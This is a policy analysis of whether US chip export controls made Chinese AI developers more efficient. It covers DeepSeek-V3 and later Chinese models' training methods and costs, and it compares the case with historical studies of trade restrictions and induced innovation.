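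V3's experts sit on different chips, so data for each token has to be sent to its experts and back. Without countermeasures, V3 would spend about as much time on this traffic as on arithmetic. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, works on two batches at once, so that the chips calculate for one while the data for the other is in transit. If arithmetic and traffic take equally long, overlapping them nearly halves the total time. But DualPipe requires each chip to use 20 of its 132 processing blocks to manage the traffic, and the system has to store two copies of the parameters.

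### Which of these methods answer the export controls?

To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, but didn't change the chip's memory or its speed in AI arithmetic. Three of the four methods (a mixture of experts, a smaller cache and 8-bit numbers) therefore don't compensate for anything the H800 lacks. Anyone can save money with them, and Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training before V3. A mixture of experts even adds traffic between chips, which is the H800's weak point.

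The clearest response to the restriction is DeepSeek's decision to train without tensor parallelism, which divides the arithmetic of each layer among several chips. The chips then have to exchange results within every layer, and Zhao and colleagues avoided the technique because the H800's links are too slow for this. They saved enough memory elsewhere to do without it, and DualPipe hides most of the remaining traffic between chips.

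DeepSeek also sends each token to experts on at most four servers. A token going to several experts on one server crosses the network between servers once, then reaches those experts over the faster links inside the server. Zhao and colleagues present this as a design for the H800, but it would work at least as well on H100s, because the links inside a server are nine times as fast as the network between servers on the H100 and only four times as fast on the H800.

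The controls also limit how many chips a company can buy, which makes every saving more valuable. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues, who include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the actual number to just over 2,000. Such a shortage gives engineers a general reason to economise, as a shortage of money does at a small company, but it doesn't direct them to a particular method.

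### What the 2.788 million GPU-hours leave out

DeepSeek reports that V3's training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Of these, 2.664 million went to the main training run, which used the 2,048 chips for about 54 days. Another 119,000 went to training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 went to post-training. The $5.6 million is the total number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, as in the H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues measured under stress, the run used close to 3 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $150,000 at 5 cents each.

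DeepSeek's V3 was cheap to train because it needed few operations. Its engineers did not get unusually high performance from each chip. At 250 billion operations per token, the main training run averaged 386 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak and only about 20% of its 8-bit peak.

DeepSeek points out that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. The larger model in its trials of 8-bit training used 21 billion parameters at a time and trained on about a trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²³ operations per run. Training it once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit numbers, to test this one method, would have taken about 8% as much compute as V3 itself. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, in testimony for the science committee of the US House of Representatives, refers to hundreds of such experiments before the final run. Cunningham estimates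 that the final run of a large model may account for a fifth or less of the total compute its developer uses for it. By that estimate, V3 would have cost at least $28 million. V3 also learned from the outputs of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and the 5,000 hours of post-training presumably don't include training R1.

DeepSeek reportedly owned far more chips than it used to train V3. Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites an unconfirmed SemiAnalysis figure of 50,000 H100s, H800s and H20s, worth about $1 billion. Running all year, that many chips would provide 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3's training would have used 0.6%.

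### Tencent's H20s

A month before DeepSeek-V3, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model trained on H20s, the slower export chip that followed the H800. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) presents this as evidence that better software can defeat controls on hardware.

The estimate that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance is far too high for training. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek-V3's 54-day training run would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s. Tencent showed that a rich company can train a good model on permitted chips if it has enough of them and accepts the extra energy use.

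Tencent also used existing software techniques, including Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a program that divides a model's data among many chips, and a 16-bit number format that Google had introduced. The H20's large memory, 96 gigabytes, made the job easier. Gupta and colleagues compare Tencent with American university laboratories, which rely on similar techniques because they can't get the best chips either. That comparison supports the idea that scarcity makes people economise, but export controls didn't cause the universities' shortage.

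### The models of 2026

Chinese developers have since built larger models that use an even smaller share of their parameters at a time. The operations in the table follow from the usual formula, except those for Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot, has not disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters, total and active | Training operations | Training chips |
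|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 Nvidia H800s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Partly Huawei |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Unclear |
| Meituan LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion, 48 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Over 50,000 domestic chips |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably Nvidia |

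V4-Flash took a quarter fewer operations to train than V3, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, before post-training, it beats V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks. The gains are larger for long texts. With a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs for each new token, and its cache is 10% the size. V4-Pro merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, reads only the most relevant ones. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation.

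DeepSeek went further in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share one cache, stored in 4-bit numbers, so the cache takes only 890 bytes per token. Most of the prompt also passes through only half of the layers, which nearly halves the computation needed to read it. This idea builds on YOCO, a design other researchers published in 2024.

DeepSeek's cache began to shrink faster around the time of the American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, which hints that scarcity matters. From the company's first model in late 2023 to V3 a year later, the cache per token shrank 5.5-fold, halving about every five months. From V3 to V4.1-Flash, it shrank 79-fold in 21 months, halving about every three months. DeepSeek names the capacity of high-bandwidth memory as one of its bottlenecks, but says it did the work because of the spread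 of AI agents, which accumulate very long texts. Memory has also become scarce and expensive for everyone, so American laboratories have had much the same incentive.

It is not clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) reports that the split between the two is unknown. Huawei could have meant post-training, which demands less of the hardware. The South China Morning Post says the most advanced Chinese models still depend on American chips for training, and Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs. DeepSeek did design V4 to run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. On both, it measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times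 in ordinary use from a program that transfers data while the chips compute. V4-Pro needs only 1 gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to devote more silicon to links than that requires.

LongCat shows the effects of hardware limits most clearly. Its developer, Meituan, says that its chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Meituan arranged the chips in groups with fast internal connections, which it says raised training speed by about 30%. It also added a table of 135 billion parameters that stores recurring word patterns, so that the chips can look them up instead of calculating them. The table takes up memory, so Meituan had to invent a way to spread it over many chips. LongCat took about as many operations to train as V4-Pro, but in outside tests it scores near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite,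 one of Google's smaller models. Adapting to weak chips therefore did not make LongCat more capable per operation than its rivals.

Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM families also include mixture-of-experts models. This is weak evidence that scarcity influenced their design, because by 2026 the method was a standard choice for large models in any country.

### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Brookings says that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and calls China's efficient training methods a direct result of the controls. Fortune (2026) is more cautious, saying that the controls may have helped Chinese start-ups learn to work with little computing power. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says that researchers with limited compute come up with "extremely smart algorithms". Huang has a commercial interest in this view, since it suggests that the United States gains little by blocking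 Nvidia's sales to China.

If scarcity speeds up innovation, Chinese models should have improved faster than the trend. Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 had not. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of a year before V3. Amodei judged V3 to be about as good as Sonnet would have been with half the training compute. A year of ordinary progress and this lower quality would together make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than American models from a year earlier, and he doubted that the real difference was that large.

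The factor of eight somewhat favors this argument, because Amodei also says that V3 matched American models only seven to ten months older. Over that period, a fourfold annual rate would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling. If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much to train as V3. The next table repeats the calculation with the lowest rate from the previous section and Epoch AI's best guess.

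| Assumed progress per year | Expected saving for a model like V3 |
|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 3.6 to 4.6 times |
| 4-fold | 4.5 to 6.3 times |
| 10-fold | 7.7 to 13.6 times |
| V3's actual saving over Sonnet | 3.6 to 7.2 times |

V3 does not stand out. It could be slightly ahead of the trend if the trend is slow, or well behind if it is fast. Amodei favours strict controls, and his company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek. But the argument depends only on a rough estimate of what Sonnet cost, which Anthropic is in the best position to know.

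Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 405B exaggerates V3's efficiency gain, because Meta chose a dense design that needed an unusual amount of computation for its quality. Meta released Llama five months before V3 and trained it on about as many tokens, with ten times as many operations per token. A tenfold gain in five months would be faster than any estimate of the trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that measured gains depend on the reference model, and this comparison is another example.

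### What American laboratories did not publish

DeepSeek publishes its methods and its models' weights, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret. A reader of the published literature would therefore overestimate China's share of the progress. Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that each raise efficiency by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls the idea that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient "flawed", partly because American companies constantly optimise their models too.

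Prices give some support to this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use. That means prices fell about sixfold per year at companies with unrestricted access to chips. Prices also reflect profit margins and better hardware, so the gain from algorithms was probably smaller.

American and Chinese companies use the savings from more efficient training differently. Amodei says that when training becomes cheaper, American companies spend as much as before or more and get a better model. This fits data from Mertens and colleagues, in which the share of the best models' performance explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%. Chinese companies with few chips release more models that need little compute, which can make them look better at finding efficient methods when they have only chosen to use those methods differently.

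### How much came from American models?

Distillation is a rival explanation for Chinese developers' efficiency. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Amodei took no position on reports of distillation and assumed, for the sake of argument, that DeepSeek trained V3 the way it said it did.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can't explain every gain. It wouldn't change V3's cache size or number of active parameters, both of which outsiders can check in the published weights. It also wouldn't change the speed of 8-bit arithmetic or the overlap of calculation with communication between chips. These methods reduce the computing resources needed to process each token, regardless of the text's content.

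Distillation could explain how much V3 learned from each token. A developer can improve a model's reasoning with a small number of good examples and very little compute. V3's post-training took 0.2% of its GPU-hours, and according to its report, examples from R1 notably improved its reasoning. If some of DeepSeek's data came from American models, American companies paid for part of the capability that people now attribute to Chinese efficiency.

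This uncertainty has grown because data now accounts for more of the progress. DeepSeek writes that it used no new algorithms in the post-training of V4.1-Flash, and that the substantial changes were all in how it produced training data. To measure how much American models contributed, somebody would have to train the same model with and without their outputs, and only the developers have the data to do that.

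### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Chinese developers mostly describe the chip shortage as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2026 DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected V4-Pro's price to fall when more of Huawei's new systems became available. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. The Asia Society reports that Zhipu had to ration its services after releasing GLM 4.7.

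Developers have reasons to complain publicly about chip shortages, since complaints can help them obtain licences or subsidies, while hardware makers have an incentive to play the shortages down. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that earlier worries about chips had eased.

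A shortage can hurt developers and still make them more inventive, so these statements don't refute the causal claim. They do count against the idea that efficient methods have made chips unimportant. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that better algorithms complement computing power rather than replace it, because developers outside China will use DeepSeek's methods to build larger models. Allen sees some merit in the view that DeepSeek's success shows the controls have failed to restrain China, but rejects the conclusion that advanced AI no longer needs huge numbers of chips.

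It is also uncertain how scarce chips were when DeepSeek built V3. Amodei estimates that if DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, its supply was within a factor of two or three of that of the major American companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, with about 100,000 chips, but would need millions by 2030. If these figures are right, V3 is a poor test of the effects of severe scarcity. The models of 2026 are a better test because the hardware gap has widened.

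### The comparison nobody has made

To isolate the effect of scarcity, a researcher would need to know how fast Chinese developers would have improved without it. One approach is to compare them with similar developers elsewhere, before and after the controls:

effect = (change in ln A, Chinese developers) − (change in ln A, unrestricted developers)

A is algorithmic efficiency, measured for example by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given score. The subtraction removes progress that everyone shares, but not other changes that happened in China at the same time, such as a growing number of AI researchers, a price war or a shift to open publication.

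Comparing companies within China would rule out many other explanations for differences in efficiency. Some companies had large stocks of Nvidia chips when the controls began and others had few, but they hired from the same universities and competed in the same market. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies with few chips should have improved faster. The rules made links between chips scarce in 2022, arithmetic in 2023 and memory at the end of 2024, so a researcher could also test whether methods that save each of these spread faster in China than elsewhere after it was restricted.

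Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closest to answering this question. They counted research papers on topics such as compression, memory use and cheaper training, and tracked the difference between China and the United States from the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China's count rose relative to America's. But because they compared numbers of papers rather than shares of all AI papers, the rise could reflect growth in China's total AI output. For example, if each country started with 1,000 AI papers a quarter, and China grew to 2,000 while America grew to 1,500, China would gain a lead of 50 efficiency papers even if the share on efficiency stayed at 10% in both countries. The data also begin in 2022, less than a year before the controls, which is too short a period to establish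 an earlier trend.

The same study measured how often developers copied software projects on GitHub around four American policy announcements. Copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers linked to China, and by 0.012 among those linked to the United States. The researchers inferred a developer's country from the time of day, which also assigns many Europeans and Indians to the Chinese group. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the last announcement, in December 2024, and that alone could have raised Chinese activity. Copying is a sign of interest in open models, but weak evidence of how efficient anyone's models are. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations.

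The conference paper *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* reports that gains on AI benchmarks followed each phase of the restrictions, and proposes ways to test whether adaptation caused those gains. The timing alone is weak evidence that it did, because benchmark scores were also rising before the restrictions and in countries that faced none.

The data from Mertens and colleagues would be a natural starting point for a better test, because they separate progress shared across the industry from each developer's own advantage. But the sample starts in October 2022, the month the controls began, so it doesn't allow a comparison with the period before them. Researchers could still compare Chinese companies that have large stocks of chips with those that have small ones, if the companies disclosed what they own.

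## What do other trade restrictions show about protection and innovation?

Nobody has isolated the effect of scarcity on Chinese AI developers, but economists have studied shortages and trade barriers in other industries. Companies that lose access to an input usually do more research on using less of it or replacing it. There is less evidence that innovation rises overall, and most of the cases studied are closer to Huawei's than to DeepSeek's.

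### Direction and amount

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that saves whatever has become expensive. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) quotes this passage as an early statement of the theory of induced innovation. The theory implies that a chip shortage should turn research towards methods that save compute. It doesn't predict whether the total amount of research will increase, because the researchers who work on those methods may simply have stopped working on something else.

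Trade restrictions may not even redirect innovation toward saving the restricted input. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu describes two opposing forces. When an input becomes expensive, the price effect raises the reward for saving it, but the market size effect lowers the reward for improving how it is used, because fewer people still use it.

In a simple calculation, a higher price for compute makes research on saving compute more rewarding only if a company's compute bill rises. A method that cuts the company's need for compute by 10% is worth 10% of that bill. Suppose the price of compute doubles. With a price elasticity of −0.7, the central estimate in Kim and colleagues' model of electricity demand, the company buys 62% as much compute as before, so its bill and the value of the method rise by 23%. With an elasticity of −1.2, it buys only 44% as much, and both fall by 13%.

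Acemoglu's 2010 paper asks when scarcity leads to more technological progress and not just a different kind. Its subject is labour. If output Y depends on labour L, other inputs Z and technology θ, technology is "strongly labor saving" when

∂²Y / ∂L∂θ < 0

Scarce labour encourages technological progress when better technology makes an additional worker less valuable. It discourages progress when better technology makes an additional worker more valuable, which is the assumption in most standard models of economic growth.

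The same test works for chips. A company that uses AI to answer a fixed number of customer questions has less use for an additional chip once its algorithms improve, so a shortage should encourage it to improve them. For a laboratory that wants the best possible model, the effect depends on whether better algorithms help more when there is more compute. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, they raise the score by the same amount at any level of compute, so a shortage should neither encourage nor discourage work on them. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important methods save more compute in larger models, those methods make an additional chip more useful, and a shortage should discourage work on them.

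Acemoglu also explains why induced progress may not be a net gain. Companies in a competitive market have already chosen the most profitable technology. If an input becomes scarce and they switch to a slightly different technology, the new one wouldn't have let them produce more, net of costs, with their original inputs. Scarcity can produce a net gain if companies were previously doing too little research, for example because others would have copied the results.

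### Fuel prices and Indian cotton

Energy prices offer a good test because they have risen and fallen sharply for reasons that inventors don't control. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, compared American patents from 1970 to 1994 with energy prices and found that higher prices led to more patents for saving energy. The quality of existing knowledge, measured by patent citations, also had a strong effect. High prices therefore have more effect when inventors have good ideas to build on, as Chinese AI developers did when they adopted published methods such as mixture of experts. But Popp measured energy patents as a share of all patents, so the result shows that prices changed the direction of invention and doesn't show whether they increased the total.

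ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019) reports a study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased innovation in clean technologies by 10% and reduced innovation in dirty ones by 6%. If clean technology makes up a fifth of an industry's innovation at the start, total innovation falls by 2.8%. The total rises only if the clean share starts above 37.5%.

The closest historical parallel to working with weaker chips is the American Civil War, which cut off much of the cotton that British mills bought from the southern United States and forced them to use lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that inventors responded with machines that made better use of the Indian fibre. As the machines spread, the relative price of Indian cotton recovered, even though its relative supply had grown. The modern equivalent would be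 software that gets more work out of Huawei's Ascend chips and so raises what developers are willing to pay for them. Hanlon's result is about which problems inventors chose to work on, so British mills may still have been worse off than they would have been with American cotton.

### French spinning mills behind the blockade

In the early nineteenth century, French cotton spinners faced much the same combination of restrictions as Chinese chipmakers do now. Britain refused to export its best machines, while a wartime blockade kept British yarn out of the French market.

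Britain banned exports of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The technology reached France anyway, but the French were slow to adopt it. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies (machines that spin many threads at once), while Britain had about 18,000. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) explains that the French obtained blueprints and hired some English and Irish engineers, but lacked the practical knowledge that comes from running the machines.

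The ban may not have caused most of the delay. Acemoglu cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that the new machines were less profitable in France because wages were lower there, so saving labour saved less money.

Juhász studied how protection affected French spinners. During the Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815), France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Smugglers and merchants found other routes, which were much longer for northern France but changed little for the south. The north therefore received far more protection, for reasons unrelated to its spinning industry. Juhász reconstructed the routes from 20 years of shipping news and compared them with the number of mechanical spindles in each region.

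The more protected regions added many more spindles. Predicted capacity was higher in a region at the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs than in one at the 25th, by about as much as the average region's total capacity at the end of the blockade. Each additional spindle that protection had given a region by 1812 was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Thirty years after the blockade, firms in the more protected regions produced more per worker. Industrial output per person was also higher there in 1860, but not later.

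This is strong evidence that temporary protection can establish an industry. It doesn't prove that the mills could have survived free trade, because France kept tariffs on British cotton goods after the war, although its cotton exports grew substantially. The mills were also adopting machines that British inventors had already designed, not inventing new ones. A jenny cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so a French entrepreneur with the blueprints could afford to build and experiment, whereas Chinese chipmakers can't obtain advanced lithography machines that way.

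### Soviet computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports of advanced electronics and other strategic goods to communist countries (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*). A popular claim is that poor computers forced Soviet programmers to invent better algorithms.

Soviet mathematicians produced some famous algorithms. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster way to multiply large numbers, and in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first method guaranteed to solve linear programs, a common type of planning problem, in a reasonable number of steps. But both were theoretical results that took little or no computer time to discover, and the country's strong mathematical tradition explains them at least as well as its weak hardware does. The claim that weak hardware led to better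 algorithms rests on examples like these, without comparing Soviet mathematicians to similar ones who had good computers.

The Soviet computer industry responded to its lag largely by imitation. From the late 1960s it concentrated on machines compatible with IBM's System/360, partly so they could run existing Western software. Historians generally treat the embargo as only one cause of the lag, along with unreliable manufacturing and rigid planning.

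### Chinese companies that lost American suppliers

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of how export controls affect innovation in China. It examines a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule listed 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the remaining 59 categories with firms that had imported products only in the dropped ones.

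Firms that had relied on controlled products imported 89.5% less of them by value from the United States and 55.4% less from the whole world, so imports from other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms increased their research spending by 49% relative to the comparison group. They applied for 65% more patents on technologies related to the controlled products and 42% more on other topics. Chinese companies that supplied such products more than quadrupled their related patent applications but didn't significantly increase their applications on other topics.

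These results are evidence against the idea that scarcity only redirects research, because the importers did more of both kinds. But the study compares firms with each other, so it can't measure whether total research in China rose. The number of active inventors at the affected firms rose by 30%, and some of the added inventors may have come from companies that then did less research. Most of the percentage increases are from a low base. For example, the share of firms that applied for any patents rose by only 2.8 percentage points. The comparison also isn't a random experiment, because officials had dropped the 18 products mainly for being less useful to the military. Liu and colleagues did control for each firm's earlier growth, research and patents.

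Liu and colleagues also cite research finding that China's own cuts to its rare earth exports in 2010 led to more innovation in industries elsewhere that depend on these metals.

More recent studies look at the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy most controlled American technology. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that the controls stimulated innovation. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that Chinese suppliers and competitors of listed firms also innovated more, with state-owned companies leading the increase. But the response to the 2007 rule came mainly from firms that the state didn't own, so government support may explain more of the recent increase.

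Listing also seriously damages firms. Albertson and colleagues examined company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that it reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, though it didn't make firms noticeably more likely to fail. The fall in revenue complicates some of the evidence on innovation, because several studies report higher research intensity, which usually means research spending as a share of revenue. If a firm's revenue falls by 58% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises to 2.4 times its previous level. Even if the firm halves its research budget, its intensity rises by 19%.

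Patent counts have a similar weakness, since a company can file more patents without improving its technology. Neither measure shows how far a company is behind its foreign competitors. A listed company may innovate more than before and still fall further behind, because it has lost access to tools and parts that its rivals keep improving.

### When other countries fill the gap

A restriction gives companies less reason to innovate if they can buy the same thing elsewhere. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino studied this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026). They used monthly trade data for 32 categories of semiconductor products from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare the products each new American rule covered with those it didn't.

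| Exports to China | Effect of American controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | no significant change |
| Chipmaking equipment from third countries | +66% |
| of which the European Union | +139% |
| of which Japan | +65% |

The additional equipment from third countries was worth about $11.5 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese buyers were preparing for tighter restrictions. If so, some of the increase is stockpiling and may not last. China's plans to expand its chip industry would probably have raised demand for equipment anyway, though the comparison with other products should remove part of that effect.

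Third countries were a poor substitute source of chips. Their chip exports to China rose at first but fell below the expected level after about eight months. No other country sells an accelerator as good as Nvidia's without using American technology, so Chinese AI developers face a worse shortage than the tool buyers did.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also found that Chinese companies on American export control lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Some of what looks like Chinese innovation in these years may therefore be a transfer of orders between suppliers. Those orders also support innovation, because they give Chinese suppliers practical experience and money for research.

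*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that losing American customers gave Chinese technology companies less reason to innovate and to file patents abroad. Export controls and import restrictions both bring customers to Chinese chipmakers, but a Chinese AI developer mainly loses access to chips.

### Research budgets in the United States

Opponents argue that the controls also reduce innovation in the country that imposes them. According to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, the American market is too small to pay for developing each new generation of chips, so companies need sales abroad. If they lose their sales in China, they have less to spend on research, while their Chinese competitors gain a protected market. Triolo makes the same argument in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* and expects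 the controls to cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment.

The New York study supports the first step of this argument, that suppliers lose money. When the United States added a Chinese customer to one of its lists, the American supplier's shares fell 2.5% further than market movements would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar companies. Suppliers dropped other Chinese customers as well, apparently for fear of breaking the rules, and over the next three years they didn't find enough new customers elsewhere to replace them.

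The effect on research is less clear. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital investment, which suggests that the companies still expected good long-term opportunities. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that American suppliers' innovation output declined. By contrast, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that after the October 2022 controls, the affected companies increased their research spending and patent applications more than a comparison group did.

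CSIS suggests the AI boom may explain this, since the companies affected by the controls were also the ones that sold AI chips. The study therefore can't show how much more research they would have done if they had also kept their Chinese sales. It also covered only 30 companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But it shows that lost sales in China needn't lead to smaller research budgets when demand elsewhere is strong. The New York study's company accounts end in 2022, before most of the boom, and many of the suppliers it covered sold electronics or industrial machinery that had no comparable surge in demand.

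Nvidia's case fits the more optimistic view while chips are scarce everywhere. In the quarter when the US government stopped exports of its H20 chips, the H20s Nvidia couldn't ship were worth only about 6% of its revenue.

American equipment makers have more reason to worry. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant drop in American equipment exports to China, so the controls had not severely damaged these companies by August 2024. But European and Japanese exports grew so much faster that the American share of the Chinese market must have shrunk. If China later buys less equipment, or makes more of its own, American companies will be competing from a weaker position.

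### From machines to algorithms

AI differs from all these cases because researchers need the scarce input, chips, to test whether a method reduces the need for it. An inventor could design a machine for Indian cotton without a supply of American cotton, and an engineer can design a more efficient engine without burning much fuel. In the earlier production-function example, halving a laboratory's compute left it with 61% to 73% of its research effort. To do as much efficiency research as before, the laboratory would have to devote 1.4 to 1.6 times as large a share of its remaining effort to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, so the loss of research effort could be larger or smaller.

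Jin and colleagues' count of Chinese papers on efficiency is the closest equivalent to Popp's patent data, but a rise in the count could mean either that efficiency took up a larger share of research or that total research grew. Popp's study suggests that Chinese developers would focus more on efficiency, but it gives little reason to expect more algorithmic progress overall.

Algorithms are also easy to copy, so a country can't keep the benefits the way northern France kept its spindles. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of its American rival's compute and discovers a method that doubles efficiency on any chip. If it publishes the method, both laboratories double their effective compute and the gap is still tenfold. If it keeps the method secret, the gap narrows to fivefold until the rival finds out. Easy copying is one of the conditions under which scarcity can produce a real gain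 in Acemoglu's model, because companies tend to do too little research when others will copy it. That gain goes to everyone who can use the method, including the country that imposed the restriction.

Chinese work spreads widely through publication. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that company researchers in each country write about the other's models. American patents rarely mention Chinese models, but companies may have legal or political reasons not to name them.

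Methods that suit only weak hardware are an exception, and Hanlon's cotton machines are a good comparison for them. A program that works around the Ascend's slow memory helps Chinese companies but is of little use to an American laboratory with Nvidia's latest chips. Scarcity is most likely to give China an advantage of its own in this kind of work, though the advantage is in making better use of inferior chips.

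Chip controls harm research less than a ban on sharing knowledge would, because they leave the exchange of ideas mostly open. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) modelled a complete cutoff of the United States from foreign science and found that the productivity of American innovation would fall by 48% across 11 critical technologies and by more than half in AI. This scenario is extreme and based on patents, but it suggests that both countries would lose a great deal if chip restrictions grew into research restrictions. Some exchange has already declined. American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the fields that US restrictions covered, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*. The drop in patent applications probably matters less for AI algorithms, which researchers usually share through papers and code.

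Published methods also leave out practical knowledge, as the British blueprints did. A paper may describe a new way to train a model without mentioning the failed attempts or how engineers kept thousands of chips working together. French spinners acquired this kind of knowledge because protection put more machines into their mills. Huawei's engineers can learn in a similar way as more customers use Ascend chips. But export controls give AI developers fewer chips to practise on, and so fewer chances to learn how to train the largest models.

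## Can better algorithms make up for less efficient chips?

Better algorithms can offset a 2.5-fold energy penalty in about a year if the goal is to reach a fixed level of ability. But they can't close the gap with a rival that runs the same algorithms on more efficient chips, because each improvement cuts both labs' electricity use by the same factor. The gap narrows only if the lab with less efficient chips finds savings that its rival can't use or doesn't know about.

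### The penalty in months

If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every H months, better algorithms offset an energy penalty p after

t = H × log₂(p) months

For a penalty of 2.5, log₂(p) is 1.32, so with a halving time of eight months, t is about 10.6 months. Other estimates of algorithmic progress lead to very different values of t. The table also shows a penalty of 5, which is roughly the largest that Huawei's Ascend 910C would have in peak arithmetic compared with Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

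| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Time to offset a penalty of 2.5 | Time to offset a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods that help equally at every scale | 1.09 | 10 years | 18 years |
| Energy per task on unchanged hardware | 1.8 | 19 months | 34 months |
| Average of four estimates | 2.5 | 12 months | 21 months |
| Inference prices, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 9 months | 17 months |
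| Training compute for a fixed benchmark score | 6 | 6 months | 11 months |

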